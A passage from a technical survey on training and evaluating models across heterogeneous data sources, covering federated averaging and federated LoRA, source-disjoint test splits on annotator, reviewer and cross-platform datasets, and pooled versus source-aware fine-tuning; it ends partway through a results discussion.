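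*Refined Analysis of Federated Averaging and Federated Richardson-Romberg* (2024) proves that all of FedAvg's bias comes from heterogeneity when the losses are quadratic, like those in the example. For other losses, random noise in the gradients can bias FedAvg even when every client has the same distribution.

### A convergence bound and its heterogeneity term

For convex losses, a standard result bounds how far FedAvg's average loss remains above the minimum after T rounds with N clients. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the excess is at most

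LΔ²/T + σΔ/√(NKT) + (Lσ²Δ⁴)^(1/3) / (K^(1/3) T^(2/3)) + (Lζ²Δ⁴)^(1/3) / T^(2/3)

Here L is the largest curvature, Δ is the distance from the initial weights to the optimum, and σ² is the variance of each client's gradient noise. In the last term, the heterogeneity term, ζ² is the average of ‖∇R̂ₖ(w\*)‖² over clients at the pooled optimum w\*. It measures how strongly, on average, each client's gradient still pulls the weights away from w\*. In the two-client example, the gradients at w\* are 0.8 and −0.8, so ζ² is 0.64.

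More local steps shrink both noise terms but not the heterogeneity term, which only more rounds can reduce. Halving it takes about 2.8 times as many rounds. The bound can approach zero because it assumes a learning rate chosen to suit the number of rounds. With a fixed learning rate, FedAvg may stay biased.

Patel and colleagues prove that this bound cannot be improved under its assumptions. They compare it with a simpler procedure, in which every client computes K gradients at the same weights and the server takes a single step with their average. The bound for that procedure has only the first two terms, so heterogeneity does not affect it. Local steps therefore do not help in the worst case, although in practice FedAvg usually needs fewer rounds. Patel and colleagues attribute the mismatch to ζ, which cannot distinguish harmful differences from harmless ones. When both curvatures in the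 example are 1, ζ² is 0.25 but the bias is zero. In their alternative bound, each heterogeneity term also contains either the difference between clients' curvatures or the rate at which curvature changes across the loss. Both are zero in that case, so the heterogeneity terms vanish.

Two other measures appear often in this literature. Gradient dissimilarity at weights w is the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the overall gradient,

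Σₖ (nₖ/n) ‖∇R̂ₖ(w) − ∇R̂(w)‖²

which is exactly the second term in the variance of pooled gradients. At the pooled optimum, where the overall gradient is zero, it equals ζ² if all clients have the same amount of data. Gradient diversity is a ratio,

Σₖ ‖gₖ‖² / ‖Σₖ gₖ‖²

where gₖ is client k's gradient. For N clients it is 1/N when all the gradients are identical, 1 when they are perpendicular, and infinite when they cancel. Li, Schmidt and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Variance Reduction improves Non-Convex Federated learning on heterogeneous data*, apply the same ratio to the clients' total movement in a round and call it drift diversity.

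The two measures can move in opposite directions. In the two-client example, dissimilarity falls from 1 to 0.42 as w goes from 2 to 0.9, while diversity rises from 0.56 to 3.9, because the overall gradient shrinks near the optimum. High diversity late in training may therefore mean only that the model is close to the optimum. Comparisons between datasets make sense only at similar stages of training.

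### Correcting drift with FedProx and SCAFFOLD

FedProx adds a penalty, (μ/2)‖wₖ − w‖², to each client's local loss to keep the client's weights wₖ close to the server's weights w. In the two-client example with unlimited local steps, FedAvg settles at 0.5, while FedProx settles at 0.615 with μ = 1 and at 0.759 with μ = 10. But with μ = 10, each round closes only about 19% of the remaining distance to that point, so reducing the bias takes more rounds. FedProx doesn't reach the shared optimum of 0.8 with any finite μ, which agrees with Li and colleagues' observation that it doesn't align the clients' optima with the shared one.

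SCAFFOLD instead corrects the direction of each step. Client k stores a vector cₖ, an estimate of its own typical gradient, and the server stores the average c of these vectors. Each local step becomes

wₖ ← wₖ − η(gₖ − cₖ + c)

so the client subtracts what is peculiar to its own data and adds the average direction. After K steps, it updates cₖ to cₖ − c + (w − wₖ)/(Kη), which is the average gradient it met during the round. At the pooled optimum in the example, c₁ is 0.8, c₂ is −0.8 and c is zero. Each client's gradient then exactly equals its stored vector, so neither client moves, however many steps it takes. With ten local steps SCAFFOLD settles at 0.8, where FedAvg settled at 0.604.

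The correction roughly doubles the traffic, because each stored vector is as large as the set of weights being trained. Clients must also store their vectors between rounds, which is difficult if a phone takes part once and never returns. The theory is also more favourable than results with neural networks. Li and colleagues cite evidence that this kind of correction gives deep networks little or no speed-up when applied to every layer. They found the highest drift diversity in the last layers of an image classifier, so their method corrects only those layers. The heterogeneity term in their bound then counts only the uncorrected layers.

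### Averaging LoRA factors

LoRA creates a problem that FedProx and SCAFFOLD were not designed for. The model depends on the matrices B and A only through their product BA, but FedIT, the simplest federated version of LoRA, averages the clients' B matrices and A matrices separately. Suppose two clients train rank-1 corrections to a single weight and end with (B, A) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both clients have learned a correction of 1, but the averaged B and A are both 0, so the server sends back a correction of 0.

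For two clients of equal size, the missing part is

mean(BA) − mean(B) mean(A) = ¼ (B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)

which is 1 in this example. The opposite signs make it an extreme case, because clients normally start each round from the same factors. If they start at (1, 1) and end at (1.2, 1.1) and (0.8, 0.9), the error is 0.02, against an average product of 1.02. Non-IID data tend to increase the error by pushing the factors further apart, but do not by themselves create it. The error is zero whenever all clients share one of the two factors.

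FFA-LoRA uses this last fact by freezing a common A and training only B, which makes averaging exact but leaves fewer weights to adapt. RoLoRA trains A and B in alternate rounds. FlexLoRA multiplies each client's factors, averages the products, and finds the closest matrix of the permitted rank. Some error remains, since the average of N rank-r products can have a rank as high as N × r. FLoRA avoids this error by stacking all the clients' factors, but the message to each client then grows with the number of clients. *LoRA-FAIR*, by Bian, Wang and colleagues, keeps the averaged factors and has the server adjust B until the product is close to the true average, but it was tested only on images.

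Rebuilding the factors introduces another error. Many pairs of matrices have the same product, so a server that computes a new pair may send clients factors quite unlike the ones they had been training. Jeon, Her and colleagues (2026), in *FedPA-LoRA*, measured this change and the averaging error with three non-IID clients on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. FedIT had a larger averaging error than FlexLoRA but a much smaller change in the factors at the start of each round. The paper's own method lets clients keep their factors and adds a penalty on the distance between each client's product and the shared product. This works like FedProx, except that it constrains only the product, not the individual factors.

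Several recent methods mainly address clients with different ranks, and therefore matrices of different shapes. *Align Before Aggregation* (Qiao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) expresses each client's update in a common set of directions before averaging, so that a low-rank client receives the same directions in each round. *Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (Malekmohammadi, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives each client a fresh random A every round, trains only B, and averages the products BA. It shows that training B alone approximates training the full weights with a noisy gradient, whose signal-to-noise ratio is r/(m + 1) for rank r and a matrix with m columns. Rank 32 therefore has four times the ratio of rank 8, and the method adjusts each client's learning rate to match. Neither paper's adjustment takes into account whether the clients' data agree.

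*FedTreeLoRA* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts averaging to differences in clients' data. All clients share the early layers, while in later layers each client mainly uses an average over clients with similar updates. An experiment motivated this design by showing that averaging only the late layers of non-IID clients did worse than no collaboration. Because the method still averages the LoRA factors B and A separately within each group, it reduces the LoRA averaging error only to the extent that similar clients have similar factors.

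| Method | How the server combines corrections | Handles unequal ranks | Acts on differences in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedIT | Averages B and A separately | No | No |
| FFA-LoRA | Averages B, with a common frozen A | No | No |
| LoRA-FAIR | Averages the factors, then adjusts B | No | No |
| FlexLoRA | Averages products, then reduces the rank | Yes | No |
| FLoRA | Stacks all factors | Yes | No |
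| Qiao and colleagues | Aligns updates, then averages products | Yes | No |
| Malekmohammadi and colleagues | Averages products, with a new random A each round | Yes | No |
| FedPA-LoRA | Averages products; clients keep their factors | Yes | Yes, through a penalty |
| FedTreeLoRA | Averages factors among similar clients | No | Yes, by grouping clients |

A method marked "No" in the last column may well still help on non-IID data by reducing the averaging error. But client drift would remain even if the server averaged the products perfectly, because drift also occurs when clients train all the weights.

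### A claim that heterogeneity can speed up training

One analysis of federated fine-tuning reaches the opposite conclusion about heterogeneity. Ling, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of Zeroth-Order Federated Tuning for Large Language Models*, study clients that have too little memory to compute gradients. Each client shifts the weights by a small random vector μz, measures the loss at θ + μz and θ − μz, and uses

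z × [F(θ + μz) − F(θ − μz)] / 2μ

as an estimate of the gradient. In one test this cut memory use from 26,571 to 10,061 MiB. In their convergence bound for non-IID clients, a term for heterogeneity has a minus sign, and they conclude that a suitable amount of it can help convergence.

Their assumption about heterogeneity is a common one: the squared distance between any client's gradient and the overall gradient is at most c‖∇f‖² + σₕ², for some constants c and σₕ². The trouble comes in the proof, which starts from an inequality of the form

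new loss ≤ old loss − p × T₁ + q × T₂

where p and q are positive. T₁ is the squared length of the average of the clients' gradients, and T₂ measures the size of the update. Ling and colleagues show that T₁ is at most a certain expression containing σₕ², and then put that expression in place of T₁. But T₁ has a minus sign in front of it. Replacing it with something larger makes the right-hand side smaller, and the inequality need no longer hold. The step requires a lower bound on T₁.

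T₁ does not need a bound, because the overall loss is the average of the clients' losses. T₁ is therefore exactly ‖∇f‖² and does not depend on heterogeneity. After this substitution, σₕ² appears only in the bound on T₂, where it has a plus sign and slows convergence, as in other analyses.

Because σₕ² is only an upper limit, any larger number also satisfies the assumption for the same clients and data. Stating a looser limit would therefore "improve" the published guarantee. With a large enough σₕ², the bound on the squared length of the gradient becomes negative, which is impossible.

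Ling and colleagues also report that training reached a lower loss when they split instruction or coding data unevenly than when they split it at random. Those experiments had only three clients, and the held-out sets were 1% of the data, or roughly 150 and 80 examples. Uneven splits may have helped in these cases, but the theorem doesn't explain why, and three clients are too few to support a general rule.

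## Tests on writers, reviewers and platforms absent from training

Theory gives reasons to expect models to perform worse on sources absent from training, but experiments are needed to measure the drop. The usual experiment trains the same model twice, once on a random split and once on a source-disjoint split with training and test sets of the same sizes. The difference between the two test scores estimates the drop in performance on new sources.

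This estimate can be wrong because the two test sets contain different examples. The score falls if the held-out people happen to write hard questions, even when the model has no trouble with their style, and it may rise if they write easy ones.

Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test examples fixed and changing only the training data. Ideally, one model trains on the training sources and another on an equal amount of data from the test sources, but few datasets contain enough labelled data from the test sources for this. Replacing only part of the training set with examples from the test sources requires less. If accuracy on the remaining examples from those sources then rises, the sources were unfamiliar and not just hard. When a dataset has thousands of sources and they are assigned to training or test at random, the two groups should be about equally hard, so comparing accuracy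 on training sources with accuracy on test sources is good enough.

### Annotators who write the questions

Crowd workers often write a dataset's examples as well as its labels. For OpenBookQA, a worker reads a scientific fact and writes a multiple-choice question with its right and wrong answers. CommonsenseQA contains multiple-choice questions that link two everyday concepts. For MNLI, a worker reads a sentence and writes another that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. A few people write most of such a dataset, and one annotator wrote 24% of OpenBookQA.

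Geva, Goldberg and Berant (*Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, 2019) fine-tuned BERT-base, a small pre-trained model, on all three datasets. Each test set contained all the examples written either by one of the five most prolific annotators or by a group of five annotators who had each written few. They compared each result with a random split of the same size and repeated the runs three or nine times. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, across the five splits of each type.

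| Dataset | Examples | Annotators | One prolific annotator held out | Five minor annotators held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | −13.5 to +8.2 | −23.3 to −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | −3.8 to +7.7 | −9.5 to +6.5 |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | −3.0 to +4.6 | −4.6 to +2.5 |

Only the minor annotators of OpenBookQA show a consistent loss, which averages 16.7 points, compared with about one point for the same type of split on the other two datasets. The 23-point drop is uncertain because its test set holds only 0.8% of the data, or about 44 questions. A single question is therefore worth more than two points, and the standard deviation across runs was 7.8 points. However, all five groups fell by more than 12 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop itself. On MNLI, each group wrote roughly 6,000 examples or more, so the small differences are probably real,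 but they go in both directions, as they would if the groups' examples differed in difficulty.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the held-out questions were just hard by moving 10%, 20% or 30% of an annotator's examples into the training set and removing the same number of others. Accuracy should rise if the model had only lacked exposure to that annotator, and stay low if the questions were hard. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, it rose by 10 to 20 points for all the prolific annotators. On MNLI it barely changed, so difficulty probably explains most of the differences there.

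Adding examples of an annotator's writing to training also raised accuracy for annotators on whom the model had already beaten the random split. For one CommonsenseQA annotator, accuracy was 7.7 points above the random split with none of that person's examples in training, and it rose further once some were added. When a writer's questions are easy, a model can therefore score above the random split and still lose accuracy because that writer was absent from training.

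This experiment covered only prolific annotators and left out the groups behind the 23-point drop. A tenth of the questions from OpenBookQA's most prolific annotator is about 130, compared with four for the smallest group.

Two other experiments suggest that BERT was learning traits of individual annotators. Adding the annotator's identifier to the input raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could be chance. BERT could also recognise some annotators from their text. Its F1 score was 0.76 to 0.91 for the most prolific CommonsenseQA annotators and 0.8 for OpenBookQA's top writer, but below 0.5 on MNLI. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and a score of 1 means perfect recognition. CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA are also the two datasets where a few examples by the writer helped.

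The right answer to a science question does not depend on who wrote it, so a model that knew the science would lose little accuracy on questions from new writers. BERT-base answered only about half of the OpenBookQA questions correctly and seems to have relied partly on the writers' habits. A stronger model has less need for such cues, so these 2019 drops may be much larger than a current model would show.

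Annotators' habits can reveal the answers to questions about videos that the model has never seen. TVQA contains 152,545 questions about television clips, each with five possible answers, written by 1,413 annotators. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, on the questions and answers alone. It chose the right answer 49% of the time, against 20% for guessing. With only the answers, it reached 47%.

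Yang and colleagues then used only the top ten annotators. Accuracy was 50.6% when all ten appeared in both training and validation. When they trained on nine and validated on the tenth, accuracy fell by between 1.7 and 20.6 points in nine of ten cases and rose by 23.2 points in the other. Each change compares accuracy on one person's questions with an average over ten people, so it reflects both the annotator's absence from training and the difficulty of their questions. In another experiment, they trained a model on 1,980 questions by one annotator and tested it on 220 more by the same person, which gives an idea of how predictable each annotator is.

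| Annotator | Accuracy after training on the other nine | Change from 50.6% | Accuracy after training on the annotator's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | 73.8% | +23.2 | 90.0% |
| w14 | 48.9% | −1.7 | 64.5% |
| w24 | 30.5% | −20.1 | 31.4% |
| w313 | 30.0% | −20.6 | 24.6% |

The two largest falls come from w24 and w313, whose questions the model could hardly answer even after training on 1,980 of them, so unfamiliarity seems to have had almost no effect there. For w118 and w14, unfamiliarity lowered the score by roughly 16 points, although one of them shows a large rise and the other almost no change. The 16-point estimate is rough because the training sets differed in size, but ranking the writers by simple drop is clearly misleading.

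Annotators also differ in effort. Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, collected 1,225 reading-comprehension questions from 73 annotators and recorded signs of shortcuts, such as working fast, copying words from the passage or listing the correct answer first. For each of seven measures, they trained on questions from the third of annotators who took the most shortcuts and tested on questions from the rest. They compared this with training on random annotators and on random questions. Training sets in all three conditions had 332 to 415 examples.

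Averaged over the seven measures, accuracy was 85.1% after training on questions from shortcut-takers and 87.5% after training on questions from random annotators or on random questions. Holding out random annotators did not lower accuracy, although the paper's introduction reports a replication of Geva and colleagues' result. Training on shortcut-takers lowered accuracy by up to 3.5 points relative to random annotators, but unfamiliarity with the test annotators may not be the reason. Shortcut-takers wrote more invalid questions and more that simple word matching could answer, so the model trained on poorer data and was tested on harder questions.

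### Reviewers on Amazon and Yelp

Reviewers choose the label as well as the text, so both unusual rating standards and unusual writing can hurt a model. The test set of the Amazon dataset in WILDS contains 75 reviews by each of 1,334 people, none of whom are among the 1,252 training reviewers. Koh and colleagues also set aside 75 reviews by each of 626 training reviewers. They assigned reviewers to the training and test groups at random, so the two groups' reviews should be about equally hard to classify.

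| DistilBERT, fine-tuned on pooled reviews | Average accuracy | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers seen in training | 74.7% | 57.3% |
| Unseen reviewers | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Difference | 2.8 points | 3.5 points |

Accuracy is about three points lower on average for unseen reviewers than for reviewers in the training data. At the 10th percentile the gap is 3.5 points, or fewer than three reviews out of 75. The 18.1-point gap for this dataset in Koh and colleagues' main results table is the difference between average and 10th-percentile accuracy among unseen reviewers. The same difference among reviewers in the training data is 17.4 points, so it has little to do with absence from training. Chance accounts for a little over a third of it, since random variation alone would put the 10th percentile at about 65%.

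Koh and colleagues could not tell how much of the rest comes from unusual standards and how much from uninformative reviews, because 75 reviews per person are too few to train on. Giving all five star ratings equal weight in training lowered 10th-percentile accuracy to 52.0%, so unequal numbers of each rating are not the whole explanation.

Three methods that use reviewer identity during training had slightly lower 10th-percentile accuracy than plain pooled training, which reached 53.8%. CORAL, which penalises differences between sources in the means and covariances of the model's internal features, reached 52.9%. IRM, which penalises features for which different sources need different classifiers, reached 52.4%. Group DRO, which minimises the loss on the source where it is highest, reached 53.3%. Like most methods for unseen sources, all three predict from the text alone, so they cannot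 rate the same text differently for different reviewers.

The same limit affects the comparison between seen and unseen reviewers. A pooled model also makes mistakes on seen reviewers with unusual standards, unless it can recognise them from their writing. The three-point drop therefore measures the participation gap, and the loss from posterior drift could be much larger. Measuring that loss requires a source-aware model.

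Koh and colleagues found no drop on Yelp, where they trained BERT on about a million reviews by 11,856 people. Average accuracy was 71.5% on unseen reviewers and 70.9% on familiar ones, and the 10th percentile was 56.0% for both. The larger number of reviewers may be part of the reason, as the bound for pooled training suggests. Yelp also has fewer training reviews per person, about 84 against 196, which gives the model less chance to learn individual habits. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the site and the model also differ.

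Koh and colleagues left Yelp out of the main WILDS benchmark because they selected datasets with large drops. The benchmark's results therefore show how large the drops from such shifts can be, but don't represent the usual size. Koh and colleagues also left out shifts over time. Models trained on reviews up to 2013 did worse on later reviews than models trained on reviews from those later years, by at most 1.1 points on Amazon and 3.1 points on Yelp.

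Shifts between product categories gave mixed results. After training on reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics, BERT scored 75.4% on those categories and 83.1% on the unseen "All Beauty" category, though beauty reviews may just be easier. On a fixed test set of clothing reviews, the shift caused a real loss, from 83.0% with training on clothing reviews to 75.2% without it. The loss was 2 points for pet supplies and smaller or absent for most other categories.

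In code completion, the loss of accuracy on unseen repositories can depend on which tokens are scored. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned a code-completion model on 5,477 GitHub repositories. Its accuracy on all tokens was 74.5% for new files from those repositories and 69.6% for files from unseen ones. On class and method names alone, it fell from 75.4% to 67.9%. Much of a program consists of punctuation and keywords that every repository shares, so the all-token average understates the loss on project-specific names, which are also what programmers most often want the tool to complete.

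### A mental-health classifier on Reddit and Twitter

Platforms can differ all at once in who writes, how long the posts are and how researchers label them. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four models on 35,556 posts from a Kaggle collection, labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, and then tested them on Reddit and Twitter.

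The main measure was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random post from a class above a random post from outside it, averaged over the classes. Chance level is 0.5. The table covers three of the four models, because the fourth had already been trained on the Reddit data.

| Test data | Posts | AUC after training on Kaggle | AUC after further training on the new platform |
|---|---|---|---|
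| Kaggle | 7,620 | 0.983 to 0.987 | |
| Reddit | 6,257 | 0.637 to 0.685 | 0.819 to 0.862 |
| Twitter | 2,883 | 0.596 to 0.611 | 0.770 to 0.961 |

Pall and Yadav report that AUC fell by 30% to 35% on Reddit and 38% to 40% on Twitter. These percentages understate the loss because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models lost 62% to 72% of their advantage over chance on Reddit and almost four-fifths of it on Twitter. The average gap between their stated confidence and actual accuracy also rose, from about 0.06 on Kaggle to about 0.5 on Twitter. Rescaling the probabilities removed most of this gap but could not improve the ranking.

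Further training on 625 labelled Reddit posts or 286 labelled tweets recovered much of the lost AUC, with an average gain of 0.216 across the four models and two platforms. The drops are averaged over five random seeds, but the gains were measured with one. The largest gain, to an AUC of 0.961, came from one model trained on the tweets. Without it, the average gain is 0.197.

The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from the platform, because nobody had labelled the Reddit and Twitter posts for mental health. Pall and Yadav instead converted the posts' existing emotion labels. On Reddit, for example, sadness and disappointment became depression, anger and annoyance became stress, and most other emotions became normal. A model that had correctly learned to recognise stress would be marked wrong on many of these posts, since an annoyed comment about a film is not a sign of stress.

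Pall and Yadav argue that the conversion does not explain the failure, because the drops were similar under three other groupings of the labels. With only two classes, normal and everything else, AUC still fell by 27% to 35% on Reddit. But every grouping starts from the same emotion labels, so a sad comment still counts as a mental-health problem. The fourth model had already been trained to predict emotions from the same Reddit data, but after training on Kaggle its AUC on Reddit was only 0.703, slightly higher than the other three models' AUCs. Having seen the Reddit text before seems to have helped little, which suggests that the problem lies in the labels, although training on Kaggle may have undone some of the effect of the earlier training.

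Post length and the mix of labels changed as well. Kaggle posts averaged 118 words, compared with 14 on Reddit and 19 on Twitter, and the models read only the first 64 tokens. Depression made up 57% of the Kaggle data, 7% of the Reddit data and 30% of the Twitter data. The Kaggle collection combines data from several platforms. If some labels came mostly from particular platforms, a model could score well on the random split partly by recognising a post's source.

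### Offensive language and hate speech across datasets and languages

In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of a new dataset from that of a new language. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, an English dataset of offensive language, and tested it on MLMA, a hate-speech dataset in English, French and Arabic. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "offensive" and "not offensive", which gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

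Macro-F1 was 0.795 on OLID and 0.431 on the English part of MLMA. Ren and colleagues call this difference of 0.364 the dataset effect, since both datasets are in English. The score fell by a further 0.065 on French and a further 0.177 on Arabic, which they call the language effect. They conclude that the drop comes mainly from different annotation standards.

Their results allow two checks on this conclusion. The first is the comparison on a fixed test set, which is possible because they also trained models on both datasets. The second is a calculation of how the change in class balance affects macro-F1. The model found 67.9% of the offensive posts in OLID, and a false-alarm rate of about 10% reproduces its score there. The last column below applies both rates to MLMA, where most posts count as offensive.

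| MLMA test set | Not offensive | Trained on OLID only | Then trained on MLMA with some OLID | Same error rates as on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.8% | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| French | 20.4% | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Arabic | 27.3% | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Even if a model recognised offensive and inoffensive posts exactly as well as before, its score would fall from 0.795 to 0.61 on the English test. Inoffensive posts are so rare there that most of the posts it labelled inoffensive would be offensive ones it had missed. Class balance and the choice of measure therefore account for about half of the dataset effect.

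Adding MLMA to the training data raised the English score by only 0.11, but the Arabic score by 0.43. The English test is thus mostly hard or unbalanced, while the Arabic test was mostly unfamiliar. This reverses Ren and colleagues' ranking, in which the dataset matters more than the language. The joint-training figures come from single runs, but the difference between English and Arabic is large.

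Adapting the model to new data can also lower its score on the old data. Training on 500 MLMA examples alone reduced the OLID score from 0.795 to between 0.435 and 0.655, depending on the language. Mixing OLID examples into the training limited the drop to about 0.04. The drop could come from a conflict between the two datasets' labelling rules or from training on data that consists mostly of offensive posts.

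In *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B separately on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages and tested each model on all 14. Two smaller Gemma models gave similar patterns. The table gives macro-F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for a few of the 182 transfers between different languages.

| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 of a model trained on the test language |
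|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Indonesian | Persian | 79 | 80 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 |

Testing on a new language therefore lowers the score by anywhere from nothing to more than 50 points. The German and Arabic test sets are balanced, so random guessing would score about 50, and the two weakest transfers scored below that. Language similarity was the best predictor of successful transfer among the factors that Bokaei and colleagues measured, with a rank correlation of 0.46. The correlation was 0.35 for overlap in the years of data collection and −0.19 for difference in dataset size. They also inspected examples and found that explicit slurs and threats transferred well even between unrelated languages, while sarcasm and historical allusions often did not. A model trained on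 Spanish caught crude Chinese insults but missed subtler ones, which a model trained on Korean handled better.

Training on all 14 languages together helped some languages and hurt others. In one run, with 1,000 hateful and 1,000 other posts per language, the model scored 67 on Persian. A model trained only on nearly the same Persian data scored 80, so adding about 26,000 posts in other languages lowered the score by 13 points. Posterior drift alone can't explain the drop, because a post's language shows which dataset's rule applies. The loss must come from limited data or from training itself. When Bokaei and colleagues combined only languages that had transferred well to one another, the Persian score rose to 83, and the average gain over single-language training was about 3 points.

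### Different labels or different text

Each language in that study also comes from a separate dataset with its own annotators, collection period and definition of hate. Bokaei and colleagues converted the labels to "hate" and "not hate" and report that most definitions are broadly consistent, but they did not measure how consistently annotators applied them. Weak transfer could therefore mean that the model misinterpreted the text, or that it interpreted the text correctly but applied another dataset's standard.

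In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) use a model of online hate in which a platform's rules and audience influence both how people write and which posts count as hateful. Many methods for unseen sources assume that only one of these changes.

The share due to labelling rules is probably small for OpenBookQA and TVQA, where the right answer to a question doesn't depend on who wrote it. It could be large for Amazon reviewers, since each person decides what four stars means. It is probably large in the mental-health study, because the test labels describe emotions. There isn't enough data to estimate it for the two studies of hate and offensive language.

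If a model recovers after training on a few labelled examples from the new source, its earlier drop in performance could have come from either the new language or the new labelling rule, because the model learns both from those examples. Training on unlabelled text from the new source would be more informative, since the model can learn only the language from it. The most direct test is to have annotators from both sources label the same texts.

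### Which split to trust

Geva et al. and Yang et al. recommend keeping annotators in the test set separate from those in the training set. Søgaard et al. (2021) called random splits too optimistic and argued for adversarial splits, which deliberately make the test data unlike the training data, for example by training on short sentences and testing on long ones. But when Liu and Dorr (2024) compared the two kinds of split in 19 languages, on the task of dividing words into their meaningful parts, they found that random splits better predicted results on new samples.

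The disagreement is partly about what counts as a new sample. More words from the same language, collected in the same way, resemble the test half of a random split, but reviews by new customers do not. For Amazon reviews, 74.7% is the better forecast of performance for people whose reviews are already in the training data, and 71.9% for everyone else. Someone building a model for a fixed group of users has no reason to prefer the lower number.

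Evidence against adversarial splits does not count against source-disjoint splits. In a source-disjoint split, chance can still decide which people go into the test set, so the test represents new people from the same population. An adversarial split represents no particular population, and the size of the accuracy drop depends on how hard the researcher tried to produce it. In Malaviya and colleagues' data, testing on randomly chosen annotators gave the same accuracy as testing on randomly chosen questions, while testing on annotators chosen for their shortcuts lowered it.

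A similar disagreement concerns the validation set, which developers use to choose settings such as the learning rate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that validation data from the training sources led to better choices for unseen sources than data from a held-out source. Koh and colleagues found that validation data from unseen sources worked as well or better. They suggest the difference may arise because WILDS datasets tend to have many sources, whereas the image datasets have a few that differ greatly. With few sources, performance on one held-out source may be a poor predictor of performance on another.

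In OpenBookQA, holding out one prolific annotator changed accuracy by between −13.5 and +8.2 points, depending on the annotator. A single source-disjoint split of such a dataset could therefore suggest either a loss or a gain, so researchers need to repeat the split with different people held out and report the spread.

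## Experiments that compare separate, pooled and source-aware training

To measure how much accuracy a pooled model loses by ignoring the source, researchers compare up to three ways of training on the same examples.

### What each comparison measures

Separate training trains one model per source, on that source's examples only. Pooled and source-aware training both use all the examples, but a source-aware model also receives the source's identity or a description of it, or has some parameters specific to each source.

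Pooled training gives the model more examples than separate training, but it also forces the model to apply one rule to every source. The change in accuracy is the gain from the extra data minus the loss from the shared rule, so pooling can improve accuracy overall even when the shared rule reduces it.

Pooled and source-aware training use the same examples, so the improvement from source-aware training estimates how much performance the pooled model loses by ignoring the source. The estimate is too low if the sources supply too few examples for the model to learn how they differ, and too high if the source-aware model has other advantages, such as an extra training objective.

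The gain also depends on whether the training data includes the people in the test set, because for anyone else the model has at most a description or some unlabelled text.

### Sixteen kinds of review

*Multi-Attribute Multi-Grained Adaptation of Pre-Trained Language Models for Text Understanding* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares all three kinds of training on product and film reviews from 16 categories, such as books, cameras and baby products. The model predicts whether each review is positive or negative.

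Their source-aware method, M2A, adds small corrections to a pre-trained model's weight matrices. All reviews share one correction, and each category also has its own. For a review from category k, the model replaces a weight matrix W with

W + ½ (w_shared + wₖ)

so w_shared learns from every review and wₖ only from category k. The shared correction is ordinary LoRA with rank 64. The category corrections use KronA, a more compact relative of LoRA that builds a large matrix from two small ones, C and D, by multiplying each entry of C by a full copy of D. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, the LoRA correction has 98,304 entries, while C and D have 768 each. All categories share C, so each further category adds only 768 numbers per matrix. The saving matters little for 16 categories and a great deal for thousands of users.

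M2A's second training objective is to fill in the 15% of words that Zhang and colleagues hide at random, so that wₖ can learn how people write about category k as well as how they rate it. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so it predicts the next word instead. The M2A scores below come from a version that fine-tunes all the model's weights rather than using the shared LoRA correction.

| Training | BERT | GPT-2 |
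|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each category | 88.16% | |
| M2A with category corrections only | 90.98% | 91.84% |
| Pooled | 92.78% | 92.86% |
| M2A with shared and category corrections | 93.86% | 92.92% |

Pooling raised BERT's average accuracy by 4.6 points over separate models. Every category improved, from 1.0 point for kitchen products to 9.5 points for MR, one of two film-review collections, where the separate model reached only 74.8%. Much of the gain comes from having more data, but its size depends on how one builds the separate models. Pooling gains just 1.8 points over M2A with only the category corrections.

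Adding the category information to BERT raised accuracy by another 1.1 points, with gains in 15 of the 16 categories and no change for books. The category corrections may account for little of this gain, however. Without the word-prediction objective, source-aware BERT scored 92.70%, slightly below the pooled model. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the objective but still hid the words, it scored 93.56%, so hiding words may help mainly by reducing overfitting. GPT-2 gained only 0.06 points from the category corrections.

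The theory predicts a small gain when the text reveals its source. For example, "small" may be praise for a camera and a complaint about a suitcase, but the text usually makes clear which product the review is about.

### Reviewers and products

Differences between reviewers should matter more. Zhang and colleagues also tested M2A on IMDB film ratings from 1 to 10 and on two sets of Yelp ratings from 1 to 5, with a separate correction for each user and each product.

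With RoBERTa, accuracy rose from 53.0% for the pooled model to 60.3% on IMDB, from 69.2% to 73.7% on Yelp-2013, and from 69.0% to 74.2% on Yelp-2014. Root mean squared error on IMDB fell from 1.15 to 0.95 points on the ten-point scale. A version that trained only the small corrections did about as well, with 60.6% accuracy on IMDB.

Zhang and colleagues then removed the corrections for users, for products or for both, using BERT.

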